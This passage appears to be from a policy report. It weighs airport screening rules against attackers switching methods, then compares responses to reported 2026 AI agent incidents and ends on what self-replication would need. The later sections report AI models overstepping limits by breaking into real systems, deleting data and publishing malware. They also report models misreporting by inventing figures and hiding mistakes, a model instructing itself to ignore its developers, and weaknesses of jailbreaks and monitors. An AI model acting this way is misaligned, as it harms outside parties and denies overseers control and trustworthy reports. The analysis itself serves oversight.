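Stewart and Mueller and the TSA both tried to answer that kind of question for body scanners. Stewart and Mueller's 2011 study used the TSA's plan for 1,800 machines, which would cost about $1.2 billion a year including staff. They assumed that a scanner had a separate 50% chance of catching the bomber, of forcing him to use a bomb that would not go off, and of forcing him to use one too small to destroy the plane. Under those assumptions, scanners would reduce an attack's chance of success by 8.6 percentage points, from 9.8% to 1.2%.

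To allow for error, Stewart and Mueller varied the risk reduction from 5 to 10 points and the loss from $2 billion to $50 billion. At the averages, 7.5 points and $26 billion, the scanners would break even at 0.615 attacks a year ($1.2 billion ÷ (7.5% × $26 billion)), or a little more than one every two years, counting only attacks that began at American airports and would otherwise have succeeded. When they repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the ranges, they found that it would take between 1.6 and 3.3 attacks a year to be 90% sure that the scanners were worth the money.

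The TSA had estimated a cost of about $650 million a year for the first 1,000 machines, roughly the number it ended up with. At that cost and with the same average benefit, the break-even rate falls to about one attack every three years. But the assumed benefit is probably too high. Stewart and Mueller's 2011 estimate for the scanner alone is more than twice their 2018 estimate for the entire checkpoint, scanners included. The estimates can differ that much because both models rely on judgment.

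The TSA's own estimate was secret until April 2024, when the government declassified part of it. *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) for the Procurement of Advanced Imaging Technology (AIT)* (TSA, 2011) compares scanners with metal detectors alone and with pat-downs for everybody. If the scanners never improved, they would reduce a capable attacker's chance of success by 21% and a less capable attacker's by 48%. The estimated total costs over 13 years were about $11.2 billion with scanners, $6.7 billion with metal detectors alone and $17.2 billion with pat-downs for everybody. Scanners also stopped more attacks than pat-downs in the analysis, so they were the better of the two new options.

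Stewart and Mueller therefore credited the scanners with a larger effect than the TSA did. Their fall from 9.8% to 1.2% is a relative reduction of 88%. Applying the TSA's percentages to their 9.8% starting point gives a reduction of only about 2 to 5 percentage points, and the full program would then break even at one to just over two attacks a year. This comparison is rough because the two analyses may define success differently.

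The agency's main conclusion also assumed that someone attacks with a bomb hidden on the body. It compared the cost of the scanners with the damage from one to thirteen attacks. That comparison can show which machine is best against such an attack, but whether to buy any of them also depends on how often attacks would happen.

### Costs outside the budget

Screening also takes passengers' time, which the ratios above leave out. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) argues that this may make security much more expensive than its budget suggests. Brian Jackson, one of the researchers, said aviation is so valuable that "even a small reduction in its usefulness and value adds up quickly." For illustration, if 2.5 million travelers a day each lose ten minutes and value their time at $30 an hour, the loss is about $4.6 billion a year, more than the checkpoint's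 $3.5 billion budget. Stewart and Mueller value PreCheck's easier screening at up to $3 billion a year, which suggests a similar scale.

RAND also questions whether adding another layer always adds protection. For example, waiting and being searched make people agitated, which could hide the signs of nervousness that behavior detection officers look for. The two layers together would then stop fewer attackers than multiplying their separate rates would suggest.

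### People who drove instead

Fear or inconvenience leads some travelers to drive, which is far more dangerous than flying. Stewart and Mueller calculate that, worldwide since 2001, an airline passenger's chance of dying in a terrorist attack has been one in 110 million per flight. If 1.5 people die on the roads for every 100 million miles driven, a driver runs about the same risk in less than a mile.

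In *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (2009), the economists Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon estimated how many people died because travelers switched to the roads after the attacks. They used federal records of fatal crashes and adjusted for long-term trends, weather, road conditions and other factors. They attributed 327 deaths a month in late 2001 to the public's response to the attacks. The effect faded, but the total may have reached 2,300, not far below the number killed in the attacks.

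Blalock and colleagues' estimate changed as they worked on it. An early report in The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) gave 1,200 deaths in the months after the attacks, which may cover a shorter period. Another version of their paper gives 344 deaths a month and about 2,170 in all. These changes do not undermine the basic finding, but the total depends on how researchers estimate the number of deaths that would have happened anyway.

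In the first 20 days after the attacks, the national rate of road deaths barely changed, although less serious injuries increased. Over the following months, deaths rose in many states far from New York, particularly in the Midwest. They rose most where people drove more. Driving increased especially in states with many highways and cars per person, and living near New York mattered less. This pattern fits the idea that people drove more because they had the roads and cars to do so, and it is harder to explain by stress near the site of the attacks.

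Most of these deaths cannot simply be blamed on airport security, because the total includes both groups Garrick Blalock described to The Cornell Daily Sun: people who were afraid to fly and people put off by "the security hassles." *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) provides better evidence on the hassles. American airports introduced the new measures at different times, so the economists could compare passenger numbers at airports that had already changed with numbers at those that had not. Five years of data helped them separate the effect of screening from the general fear of flying.

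Research on post-9/11 airport screening found that screening checked baggage reduced passenger numbers by about 6%, and by about 9% at the 50 busiest airports. Replacing private checkpoint screeners with federal ones had little effect. Stewart and Mueller cite this research in estimating that security measures cause 500 or more extra road deaths a year, because some people drive instead of flying.

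The estimate of 500 deaths a year seems high, at least on simple assumptions. If screening keeps 35 million travelers a year off planes, and half of them each drive 500 miles alone instead, about 130 people would die at a rate of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles. If all of them drove, about 260 would die. Reaching 500 would take longer trips or more travelers. The effect may also have shrunk since baggage screening was new, as airports improved their equipment and passengers got used to being screened.

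In the illustration above, the checkpoint saves about 1.6 lives a year by stopping bombers who try, so even two extra road deaths a year would cancel that benefit. But the 6% fall came from baggage screening, which the 2018 model leaves out, and the evidence does not show how many people now avoid flying because of the checkpoint.

The driving deaths also suggest how many lives reassurance could save. If visible precautions in late 2001, such as the soldiers with unloaded guns, had prevented a tenth of the 2,300 deaths by persuading people to fly, they would have saved about 230 lives even if they stopped no attackers.

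## Whether attackers switch methods when one is blocked

Suppose a terrorist can attack an airliner by method A, which succeeds 40% of the time, or method B, which succeeds 30% of the time. He chooses A. If the government then makes A impossible and he switches to B, his chance of success falls by only 10 percentage points. The table shows how this reduction changes with the success rate of the alternative.

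| Government's measure | Attacker's best option | Chance of success | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 40% | – |
| Block A, when B succeeds 30% of the time | B | 30% | 10 points |
| Block A, when B succeeds 40% of the time | B | 40% | None |
| Block A, when B succeeds 5% of the time | B | 5% | 35 points |
| Halve the success of every method | A | 20% | 20 points |

If attackers switch methods freely, blocking their best method reduces their chance of success only by the difference between it and the next best one. Suppose method A succeeds 40% of the time and method B, the next best, succeeds 30% of the time. Banning A lowers the attacker's chance of success from 40% to 30%. Making A harder can't achieve more than that, because the attacker prefers B once A succeeds less than 30% of the time. Halving the success rate of every method would lower the attacker's chance to 20%, so it is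 better than banning A. The ban would be better if B succeeded less than 20% of the time.

The economist Walter Enders makes a similar distinction in an article from the University of Alabama. Freezing a group's money has an "income effect" because the group can afford less of everything. Airport screening has a "substitution effect" because it makes one kind of attack harder to carry out than the others. According to *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), economists usually model these choices as a game where the government sets its policy first and the terrorists then decide how to attack.

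The example assumes that every attacker switches. If half of them gave up when the government blocked A, the average chance of success would fall to 15%, which is 25 points lower than without the ban. The value of a ban therefore depends on how many attackers switch and how well the alternative works.

### Hijackings before and after 1973

The best-studied case is the screening of all passengers and carry-on bags for weapons, which American airlines had to begin by 5 January 1973. Hijackers seized or tried to seize American airliners 124 times from 1968 to 1972, but only 11 times from the start of 1973 until the autumn of 1976.

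The economist William Landes estimated how much of the fall in hijackings was due to security in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, published in 1978. He used data up to the end of 1972 to relate the number of hijackings to hijackers' chances of arrest and prison and the length of their sentences. He then projected how many hijackings would have happened if universal screening had never begun and the chance of arrest had stayed at its 1972 level. The projection was 41 to 60 higher than the actual number, although his closing summary gives the upper figure as 67.

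Hijacking might have been a fad that was ending anyway. Hijackings also declined abroad, from 174 in 1968–72 to 56 in the next few years. Landes therefore added foreign hijackings to his calculation as a measure of the fad. He estimated that halving the fad in the peak years would have prevented about 20 American hijackings, while raising the chance of arrest from 45% to 80% would have prevented about 70. This is good evidence that deterrence mattered, although his measure of the fad is imperfect because foreign governments were also tightening security.

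Landes counted only hijackings, so his study cannot show what deterred hijackers did instead. Many of them probably had no good alternative. In 1969, 96% of hijackers wanted to reach Cuba, and planting a bomb or kidnapping a diplomat would not have got them there. By 1972 only a quarter were trying to go to Cuba, and others wanted ransom money. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper had parachuted from an airliner with $200,000, and seventeen people tried to copy him without success. The jumpers had used two types of aircraft with a rear door, and a modification kept that door shut in flight. This very narrow fix left would-be imitators with the forward doors, which were much more dangerous because the plane was likely to hit the jumper. Landes also credits the arrests, shootings and long sentences that had made the crime unattractive by the end of 1972.

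Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, studied 826 successful and attempted hijackings worldwide up to 1985. They measured the time between attempts and adjusted for the hijackers' motives and other factors. Their estimates imply that the rate of attempts on flights from American airports fell by about 80% after early 1973. They could not attribute the drop to metal detectors alone, because within a month the United States had also reached an agreement with Cuba on punishing hijackers and ordered police to stand at every checkpoint.

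Dugan and her colleagues concluded that these measures reduced ordinary hijackings but not terrorist ones. The evidence that the measures didn't reduce terrorist hijackings is weak. They estimated that terrorist hijackings fell by 47%, compared with 63% for other hijackings, but the terrorist estimate is based on only 123 cases. Its margin of error runs from a fall of more than three-quarters to a rise of about 17%. They acknowledge that the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

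The improvement also did not last. Hijackers made 20 attempts on flights from American airports in 1980 and 21 in 1983, with metal detectors still in place. Some must have got weapons past the checkpoint or used nothing a metal detector would find.

### Whether the attacks moved elsewhere

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined the attacks that Landes had left out. Enders and Sandler modeled quarterly counts of several kinds of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 together, so that a change in one could affect the others, and tested whether the counts shifted after a new policy began. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats decreased, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions (seizing a building and holding hostages) increased. *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight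 against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) had already reported a similar shift from hijacking to other kinds of hostage-taking.

The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* describes Enders and Sandler's result as one-for-one substitution, which would mean that metal detectors changed the kind of attack without reducing the number. It presents this as a correction to Landes, but the two studies covered mostly different people. Landes studied all hijackers of American planes, including fugitives trying to reach Cuba, who did not turn to assassination in Europe when they could no longer hijack a plane. Enders and Sandler studied international terrorists, and Dugan and her colleagues found only five terrorist hijackings that began in the United States up to 1985.

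Dugan and her colleagues found no clear fall in terrorist hijackings after 1973. If terrorists kept hijacking planes about as often as before, the extra kidnappings need another explanation. Clauset, Heger and colleagues (2010) argue in *The Strategic Calculus of Terrorism*, using the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, that competition between groups and public opinion also affect which tactics terrorists use, so a change in tactics after a new security measure is not always a response to it. But the hijacking and kidnapping findings come from different records, and Dugan's estimate is too uncertain to rule out a large fall in hijackings.

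Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) reviewed the evidence in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies* for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that assesses research on social policy. They found more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, but only seven were reasonably rigorous tests of whether a policy worked. Five of the seven covered airport screening. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programs, summarizes the combined result as about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period studied. The total number of attacks did not change significantly.

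The five studies are weaker support for substitution than they appear, partly because they were far from independent. Enders, Sandler or their colleague Jon Cauley worked on most of them, and the studies used overlapping records of the same attacks. All the data came from before 2001. Counting attacks also treats a kidnapping with one victim as equal to a hijacking with 200 hostages. If groups replaced every hijacking with a kidnapping, the total would stay the same even though far fewer people were in danger.

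Attackers can also switch to more harmful methods. Enders and Sandler found that fortifying American embassies reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations. In an article by the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that attackers had moved from targeting buildings to targeting people, possibly with fewer incidents but greater human harm.

Later research has done little to settle whether attackers switch methods. In *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, Sydes, Hine and colleagues (2023) searched 63,763 records for good evaluations of what police, courts and prisons do about terrorism. They found 70, and only one measured whether attacks had moved elsewhere. The review was not about airports, but it shows that even careful evaluations rarely check for substitution.

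### Six ways to adapt

Attackers can also defeat a security measure without changing method. Stewart and Mueller cite six adaptations listed by the researchers Brian Jackson and Tom LaTourette, which appear below with examples from aviation.

| Adaptation | Example |
|---|---|
| Substitute the target or location | Putting bombs on cargo planes instead of in a passenger cabin |
| Substitute the tactic | Bombing an airliner instead of hijacking it |
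| Hide from or deceive the defense | Disguising a liquid explosive as a soft drink |
| Avoid the defense at the target | Having an airport worker take a bomb around the checkpoint |
| Attack the defense directly | Shooting the officers at a checkpoint |
| Absorb the effects of the defense | Sending several bombers and expecting to lose some |

Only the first two are substitution. The distinction matters because better screening may catch a disguised bomb but won't stop one that never passes through the checkpoint. Measures that work against many methods can also fail, since a group can deceive the police or recruit people with clean records.

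### The unwitting passenger and the insider

Stewart and Mueller tested two of these adaptations in their 2018 model, which normally gives a bombing attempt a 93.1% chance of failing.

In one test, Stewart and Mueller assumed that a terrorist tricks an innocent passenger into carrying the bomb, as happened to the pregnant woman whom El Al's officers stopped in 1986. Intelligence, the police and the no-fly list are of no use here because the passenger has done nothing suspicious, so the attack's chance of failure drops to 88.6%. But the bomb is harder to build, because it must go off without its carrier's help. When Stewart and Mueller raised the chance of a faulty bomb from 35% to 50% to reflect this, the attack's chance of failure rose to 91.2%.

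In the other test, the attacker has an accomplice at the airport, as in Somalia in 2016, when an airport employee gave the bomber the laptop after he had passed through security. Stewart and Mueller removed the checkpoint, the dogs and several other airport layers from the calculation and got an 88.3% chance that the plot would fail. They say this figure includes a 5% chance that random checks on staff would stop the plot, but it seems to omit it. Including it gives 88.9%. Screening all airport workers as thoroughly as passengers would raise the figure to 91.8%.

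Stewart and Mueller conclude that it is hard to imagine an adaptation that would dramatically improve a bomber's odds. In either test, his chance of success would rise from about 7% to between 11% and 12%, a large relative increase, but he would still usually fail. More importantly, both tests cover only a bomb that a passenger carries onto an airliner. They measure how well the system copes with deception and evasion, but not what happens if the attacker chooses a cargo plane or a crowded station.

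### The case that switching is costly

People who defend narrow rules can accept that attackers switch methods and still argue that each switch makes an attack harder, because a bomb that can escape detection is harder to build. Neither Reid's shoe bomb nor Abdulmutallab's underwear bomb exploded. These failures are consistent with the argument, but two cases are too few to prove that screening made the bombs worse.

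Many attackers are also less capable than the word "adaptive" suggests. In their 2013 study, Stewart and Mueller cite research by Michael Kenney, who interviewed dozens of officials and intelligence agents and studied court records in Spain and Britain. He found that Islamist militants there planned badly, made many mistakes and had a limited ability to learn. In the 2018 model, Stewart and Mueller assume that a bomber working alone would build a faulty bomb 80% of the time. They put his chance of destroying the plane at about 1 in 50, even though the police are less likely to notice someone working alone.

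A ban is more likely to stop someone who can only copy an existing plan than a skilled group, because he may give up when the government blocks that plan. But he was also less likely to succeed without the ban, so incompetence does not always strengthen the case for one. Governments also cannot rely on attackers being incompetent. Stewart and Mueller wrote in a 2013 study that no terrorist in the United States had managed to set off even a simple bomb since 11 September 2001, but the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 ended that record.

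Studies of imitation give some support to Hawley's case for blocking known methods. Dugan and her colleagues found that hijackings became more frequent after a run of successful ones, but not after failures. They also cite earlier research on American hijackings from 1968 to 1972, in which each successful hijacking for ransom led to about two more attempts, with a median delay of 44 days. These results suggest that a ban is most useful soon after a method has worked, but the general rule on shoes came years after a bomb that failed.

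Attackers may also abandon aircraft, which Stewart and Mueller call the most sensible adaptation. They count 124 Islamist terrorist plots in the United States after 11 September 2001 and up to 2018, none of them against an airliner there. If each plot had independently had a 5% chance of targeting one, the probability that none did would be about 0.2%. This suggests that something steered plotters away from airliners, but it could have been the hardened cockpit doors, the checkpoints, the passengers or the ease of attacking other targets.

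Moving attackers to another target can reduce the expected loss even if they succeed more often there. Suppose an attack on an airliner has a 7% chance of causing a $25 billion loss, the average in the 2018 model, while an attack on the ground has a 50% chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected loss falls from $1.75 billion to $500 million. Most of the $25 billion is economic disruption, so much of the reduction depends on people reacting less strongly to an attack on the ground. If both attacks would kill the same number of people and cause the same alarm, moving the attacker to the easier target would increase the expected loss.

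Barnett was not sure that hardening aircraft would send terrorists to other targets, and suggested, partly as a joke, that stronger defenses might make aircraft more attractive. Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula fits his doubts better than the American plotters do, since it switched from hiding explosives in underwear to hiding them in cargo but kept attacking planes.

### When a narrow rule is worth having

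Even by Schneier's standard, a method-specific rule can be worth having if it forces attackers into more than a minor change. It should meet four conditions:

1. The next best method is clearly less likely to succeed, or would do much less damage, or enough attackers would give up rather than switch.
2. Officers can enforce the rule well enough to make the forbidden method worse than the alternative.
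3. The benefit is greater than the full cost, including travelers' time.
4. Officials review the rule and end it when it no longer meets the other conditions.

The lighter ban failed the first condition because passengers could still carry matches. The limit on liquids was easier to justify because officers in 2006 had no quick way to recognize a liquid explosive, but that justification weakens wherever airports install scanners that can recognize one.

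The rule on shoes would roughly break even, but only if no scanner could examine shoes and every bomber knew to use his. A shoe bomber would then have a 9.9% chance of success without the rule, compared with 6.9% for someone who hid a bomb elsewhere. With Stewart and Mueller's figures of 0.15 attempts a year and a $25 billion loss, each percentage point of risk reduction is worth $37.5 million a year (0.15 × 1% × $25 billion), so the 3-point gap would be worth about $110 million a year. The rule would cost travelers about $114 million a year if half of the 2.5 million who fly each day spent 30 seconds on their shoes and valued their time at $30 an hour.

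That calculation also assumes that the checkpoint stops 30% of bombs hidden elsewhere. If it stops only 5%, as the covert tests of 2015 suggest, a bomber who cannot use his shoes still has a 9.4% chance of success. The rule then lowers his chance by only half a percentage point, which is worth about $19 million a year. These figures leave out anyone the rule deters from trying at all, but they show that a narrow rule achieves little if a bomb can get through the checkpoint almost as easily in a bag.

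## Responses to AI agent incidents in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to cut off foreigners' access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order concerned people who might misuse a model. By the autumn Anthropic and OpenAI had also disclosed cases in which AI agents entered computers or used websites without authorization. Most of the responses to those cases came from the companies themselves.

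### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, but kept its other models available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

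Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Fable 5's safeguards are partly meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. The order was therefore a response to possible misuse, and no agent had acted alone.

The company objected that the jailbreak it had seen found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work without a jailbreak. If that is right, the order had the same defect as the ban on cigarette lighters, which still let passengers carry matches. Anyone who lost access to Fable 5 could have switched to a competitor's model.

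Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. The company distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which work only in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of abilities. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected someone eventually would. It suspected that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak. If so, withdrawing every model that has one would stop nearly all new releases by the leading companies. Anthropic preferred to rely on several defenses at once, including monitoring and keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

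Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument. The government had given the company only verbal evidence, so outsiders cannot tell what else officials knew. A demonstration on minor flaws also doesn't show the most a skilled attacker could do with the same jailbreak. But these are reasons to suspend access for everyone, and the order applied only to foreigners, even though an American could have used the jailbreak just as well.

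The mismatch probably arose because officials used export controls, which govern what foreigners may obtain. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of such controls. The law firm advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality. Such checks would let a company obey a similar order without shutting out Americans, but would not make the model harder to misuse.

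The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, 18 days after they began (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Like the laptop ban of 2017, the order gave those it affected a strong reason to satisfy the government quickly. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had been using the model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts."

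### Break-ins during safety tests

In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their intended controls, reached the internet and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models accessed a limited amount of private data. OpenAI described this as its most severe incident of the kind, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

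Anthropic reported three break-ins by its own models on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In August the company found a fourth case, from January, that its search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records, checked 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious.

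All four cases began as exercises in which Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Claude was wrongly told that it had no internet access. One Claude model, Mythos 5, published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Another, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

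Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, the company withdrew that explanation as too strong. It now thought the models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

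The two explanations call for different remedies. If the faulty connection was the whole problem, disconnecting the test environment would solve it. Anthropic acknowledges that this would have prevented these break-ins, and Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the year's incidents. But if the models are reckless, they could also cause harm where somebody has deliberately given them internet access, and better isolation for tests would not prevent that.

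Newer models seem less reckless. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and for Opus 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% figure may be a poor guide to how they would behave on the real internet.

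Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the first three incidents. The filters that ship with Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, would have blocked two. Another monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the incident as having no real stakes. A monitor that accepts an agent's account of its actions can repeat the agent's mistake, in which case it adds little protection.

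The companies responded with measures that were not specific to one break-in. Anthropic tightened its monitoring, strengthened its training and testing environments, and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and gave METR access to its records and staff for at least eight weeks. Anthropic paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some releases or offered models to selected partners first, but neither stopped developing new models.

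### OpenAI's disclosure rules

On 4 September a group of outside researchers reported that AI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that the agents were its own and it had not told the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

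OpenAI had signed a European Union code of practice that set deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that a little-used website full of agents' messages did not clearly fit either category. The code had no clear category for an event that hurt nobody but showed that agents were doing something their developer had not intended.

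On 16 September OpenAI published its own rules, which cover misbehavior more generally. Any employee can now flag a suspected case for the safety teams to review. The company promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other organizations, can take longer. Staff who think their managers are wrong to keep a case private can appeal to senior leadership.

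Six reports accompanied the rules. In one, a model looked online for other people's access keys and then invented earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. In another, models in training tried to hide mistakes and made up missing historical data. In a third, agents told to use only local files uploaded a workbook to public websites so that other agents could fetch it.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed the behavior in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, eleven months before publication. Perhaps OpenAI noticed that incident only later. If so, the case shows a limit of the new deadlines, which can speed up a report only after someone realizes there is something to report.

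The rules are also voluntary. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards, and that the company hoped to help shape future regulation. Until such regulation exists, OpenAI decides which cases qualify and can change its deadlines at any time. Disclosure still has an advantage over a ban on one technique, because other developers can check their own models for the same behavior, even if nobody had thought to prohibit it.

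### Anthropic's internet suspension

Anthropic published another set of cases on 9 October. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the real-world effects minimal and the behavior much less serious than the break-ins. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. The company briefed the White House and notified each agency.

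In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic told police about it on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted.

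Anthropic described most of these cases as "persistence," meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company began changing Claude's training to make this less likely. It also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it was confident it could monitor and control its agents, according to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting.

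Anthropic's suspension of internet access in evaluations came closer than the other responses to a ban on an agent tool, but it was far broader than a rule against one program. An agent that cannot reach any outside website cannot submit a false tip, enter a company's database or evade a fee, so Anthropic did not have to guess which of these an agent would try next. The suspension does not cover Anthropic's ordinary internal use of Claude, where it had found some of the incidents, or agents that customers run. Tests without the live internet also reveal less about how a model will behave when it has access.

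Anthropic set a condition for ending the suspension, which the TSA did not do for the shoe rule. But Anthropic did not say what level of control would be enough, and only it can decide when it has reached that level.

### Australia and late notice

According to the same Ukrainian article, OpenAI's agents had also worked together to break into websites, including some run by the Australian government, in search of information. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, and that the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

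The delay is a good reason for new rules in Australia. A duty to notify victims promptly would apply however an agent got in, and it would let a website's owner repair the weakness before anyone else used it. It would not have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal, and it would have helped Philadelphia's police little unless it also required Anthropic to look for such incidents sooner. The company found these cases only in a review that began in July.

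### Broad aims and narrow reach

The table compares four of the responses.

| Response | Trigger | Who was bound | Aimed at | Ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 12 June | Reported jailbreak of Fable 5 | Anthropic; in effect, all users of two models | Two named products | Yes, on 30 June |
| Requirements for Anthropic's testing partners, in place by September | Break-ins during tests | Partners running unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards | A test setup that all four break-ins shared | In force in September |
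| OpenAI's disclosure rules, 16 September | Criticism over the wiki incident | OpenAI, voluntarily | Misbehavior by any method | Ongoing process |
| Anthropic's internet suspension, October | Unintended actions on real websites | Anthropic's internal evaluations | Access that many incidents required | When Anthropic is confident of control |

The government's order applied to the most people but had the narrowest target. The companies chose broader targets, partly because they could see from their own records what the incidents had in common. But each company's measures bind only itself or its partners, so neither Anthropic's suspension nor OpenAI's disclosure rules will prevent a break-in if another developer connects a reckless model to the internet by mistake.

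### No self-copying agents

None of the incidents described here is known to have been an outbreak, in which agents copy themselves to other computers and keep running there. In each of the four break-ins by Claude, a single instance worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. The software that Mythos 5 published spread to 15 systems, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it contained a copy of the model.

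Some of OpenAI's cases involved more coordination. Models in separate training runs exchanged requests and answers through an internal software repository. An unreleased model also wrote instructions into the summaries it used to continue long tasks, including some to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. The instructions could carry over from one stretch of work to the next, but the model was still running on OpenAI's computers, where the company could shut it down.

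## Whether banning the agent tools of a first outbreak would repeat the pattern

Richard Reid had been in prison for years when the TSA made travelers take off their shoes, so the rule could only work against another bomber. A government that banned an agent tool during an outbreak would be acting against copies that were still running, as well as any future outbreak. Nobody has yet faced that choice, because no outbreak is known to have happened. But tests of self-replication give some evidence about what agents need in order to spread and how easily they could do without a particular tool.

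### What an outbreak needs

*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for AI agents, divides self-replication into four tasks. An agent has to obtain resources, get a model's weights, install them on another computer, and keep running there for a long time. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

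An outbreak needs a model the agents can run, computing power, the money or stolen access to get it, and software through which the model can act. An agent framework supplies only the software.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models, and no company can switch off the copies. Claude and GPT models run on servers that their developers or partners control, so an agent would have to steal the weights to run the same model elsewhere.

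Computing power is fairly cheap. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of renting hardware for a small but capable model at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,400 a month. An agent that breaks into someone else's computer can use that hardware without paying.

Harmful instructions can also spread without any model copying itself. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal testing system found instructions that passed from agent to agent in simulations, which OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026. Agents copied the instructions into their emails and files, where other agents could read them. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations. Outside simulations, such instructions could spread through many lawful systems at once, though this would not strictly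 be an outbreak, since the agents would be running with their owners' permission.

### How close agents are to spreading

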